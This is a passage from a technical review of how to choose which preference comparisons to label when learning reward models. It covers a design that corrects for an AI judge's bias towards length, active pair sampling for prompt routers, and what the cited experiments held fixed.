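For example, suppose an AI judge labels 1,000 comparisons with nearly even outcomes. In each, the first response has one more correct citation than the second. It is one page longer in 90% of the comparisons and one page shorter in the rest. If the judge's bias towards length were known, the labels would provide 250 units of information about the reward for citations. If the bias is unknown, $A=D=250$ and $C=200$, so only $250-200^2/250=90$ units remain. The 1,000 labels then provide as much information about this reward as 360 labels from an unbiased judge. If the longer response had more citations in half of the comparisons, the overlap $C$ would be zero and no information would be lost. If the longer response always had more citations, only human labels could separate the reward for citations from the judge's bias towards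 length.

Du and colleagues' nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD) minimises half the trace of $K$ times the inverse of this remaining information. Nuisance parameters, here the biases, must be estimated but are not of interest in themselves. The criterion is the trace formula adjusted for the information lost in estimating the biases, and it keeps the variance factor $\sigma'(u)$.

They prove a *local minimax bound*, which is a lower limit, to leading order, on the worst-case value gap of any estimator for a given design. The worst case is taken over parameters within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of a chosen point. They then construct an estimator that attains the bound, including its constant. Matching the constant supports the word "optimal" better than a bound with an unspecified constant does, although the result assumes that $W$ describes the judge's bias correctly.

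In practice the developer has to learn $W$ from earlier labels. With $m$ independent earlier observations and $n$ new labels from the judge, the expected gap is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi}{n}+\frac{C_P}{m}.$$

The first term is the minimum gap when $W$ is known, and the second is the increase caused by errors in learning $W$. In one simulated example, $\Phi=50/49$ and $C_P=25/98$, so learning $W$ from a quarter as many observations as new labels doubles the gap. Such errors can change which design is best. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 AI labels, a design that ignored the overlap did better than NAOD when there were few earlier observations. NAOD did better once there were about twice as many earlier observations as new labels of each type.

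For a test on real preferences, Du and colleagues replayed 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with stored labels from 17 AI judges. They allowed 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 labels from the judge, in 15 combinations, and repeated each on 15 random splits of the data. The table shows averages over all judges, budgets and splits:

| Selection of comparisons | Value gap (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human choices |
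|---|---|---|
| Closest to 50:50 (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Trace criterion, ignoring overlap with bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's value gap was 29.1% smaller than that of an otherwise identical design that ignored the overlap, and 18.9% smaller than that of D-optimal selection. NAOD outperformed the design that ignored the overlap at all 15 budgets, but for a fixed number of human labels, this advantage shrank as the judge supplied more labels.

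Without the adjustment for bias, the trace criterion, which weights by policy value, had a larger gap than D-optimality, so the adjustment seems to have mattered more than the weighting. The gap is relative to a reward that Du and colleagues fitted to other human labels, not to a known true reward, and both the reward and the bias had only two dimensions. Predictions of actual human choices improved very little.

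### Choosing a model for each prompt

A policy can also be a rule that sends each prompt to one of several language models. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) studies how to collect comparisons for such a router. The router's quality is the average score of the models it selects, with no KL penalty, so small errors in the estimated scores lower it only if they change which model ranks first.

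For each prompt, their method estimates the probability $m$ that one model beats another, for every pair of models, and selects a pair with probability proportional to $m(1-m)$, the variance of the label. It therefore favours near-ties. It selects a pair with a 95:5 split about a fifth as often as an even one, whereas T-PILAF would select it 5.5 times as often as an even pair that is equally common under ordinary sampling. Roy and colleagues want more labels where it is hard to tell which model is better, while Feng and colleagues want to compensate for the small amount of information in each label from a lopsided pair.

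The final step fits Bradley–Terry scores to the estimated probabilities and uses the observed labels to correct them. This keeps the method valid when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case it estimates the best-fitting scores. Roy and colleagues prove that the router's expected loss shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

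The rate alone does not show that their sampling rule is the best, because uniform sampling also gives every pair a fixed share of the labels, which is enough for an error of this order. The square-root effect from the $K=\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$ example also appears here. For two equally important pairs whose labels have variances of 0.25 and 0.09, dividing the labels equally or in proportion to these variances gives a total error variance of $0.68/n$ for the two probabilities. Dividing them in proportion to the standard deviations, 0.5 and 0.3, gives $0.64/n$.

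In simulations with 1,000 comparisons and three or five models, the method usually had a smaller loss than uniform sampling when both estimated scores the same way. Roy and colleagues also replayed stored comparisons and measured how often the router's ranking of two models agreed with the recorded choice. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, agreement approached 80% after 100 comparisons, while uniform sampling did little better than chance. The method also did much better than uniform sampling on about 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On a newer dataset from LMArena, restricted to five leading models, neither method did much better than guessing after 300 comparisons. When all pairs are nearly tied, their variances are nearly equal, and the rule is almost the same as uniform sampling.

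### What the experiments hold fixed

The results of these four studies are hard to rank against one another, because each gives the developer a different choice:

| Study | Held fixed | Chosen by the method | Labels in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Prompts, number of labels | How to generate the two responses | Reward model |
| Han and colleagues | Pool of responses, one batch of labels | Which pairs, or which prompts, to label | Simulation, sentiment classifier, stored human labels |
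| Du and colleagues | Pool of comparisons, human sample, method of fitting | Which comparisons the AI judge labels | Simulation, stored human and AI labels |
| Roy and colleagues | List of models, number of labels | Which two models to compare on each prompt | Simulation, stored human and GPT-4 labels |

A developer could combine the methods by generating a pool with PILAF's tilted policies and then selecting pairs from it by the trace criterion, but none of the four studies does this.

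None of them collected new human labels for the comparisons its method selected, either. Stored labels preserve real disagreement between people, but an experiment that reuses them can select only comparisons that someone has already labelled. Labels from a reward model follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and contain none of the careless mistakes that people make. These mistakes affect lopsided pairs most. If 2% of clicks are random, the estimated reward difference falls from 0.41 to 0.40 for a 60:40 pair, but from 4.6 to 3.9 for a 99:1 pair. More labels would not remove this error, and a method that oversamples lopsided pairs would give it more influence on the fit.
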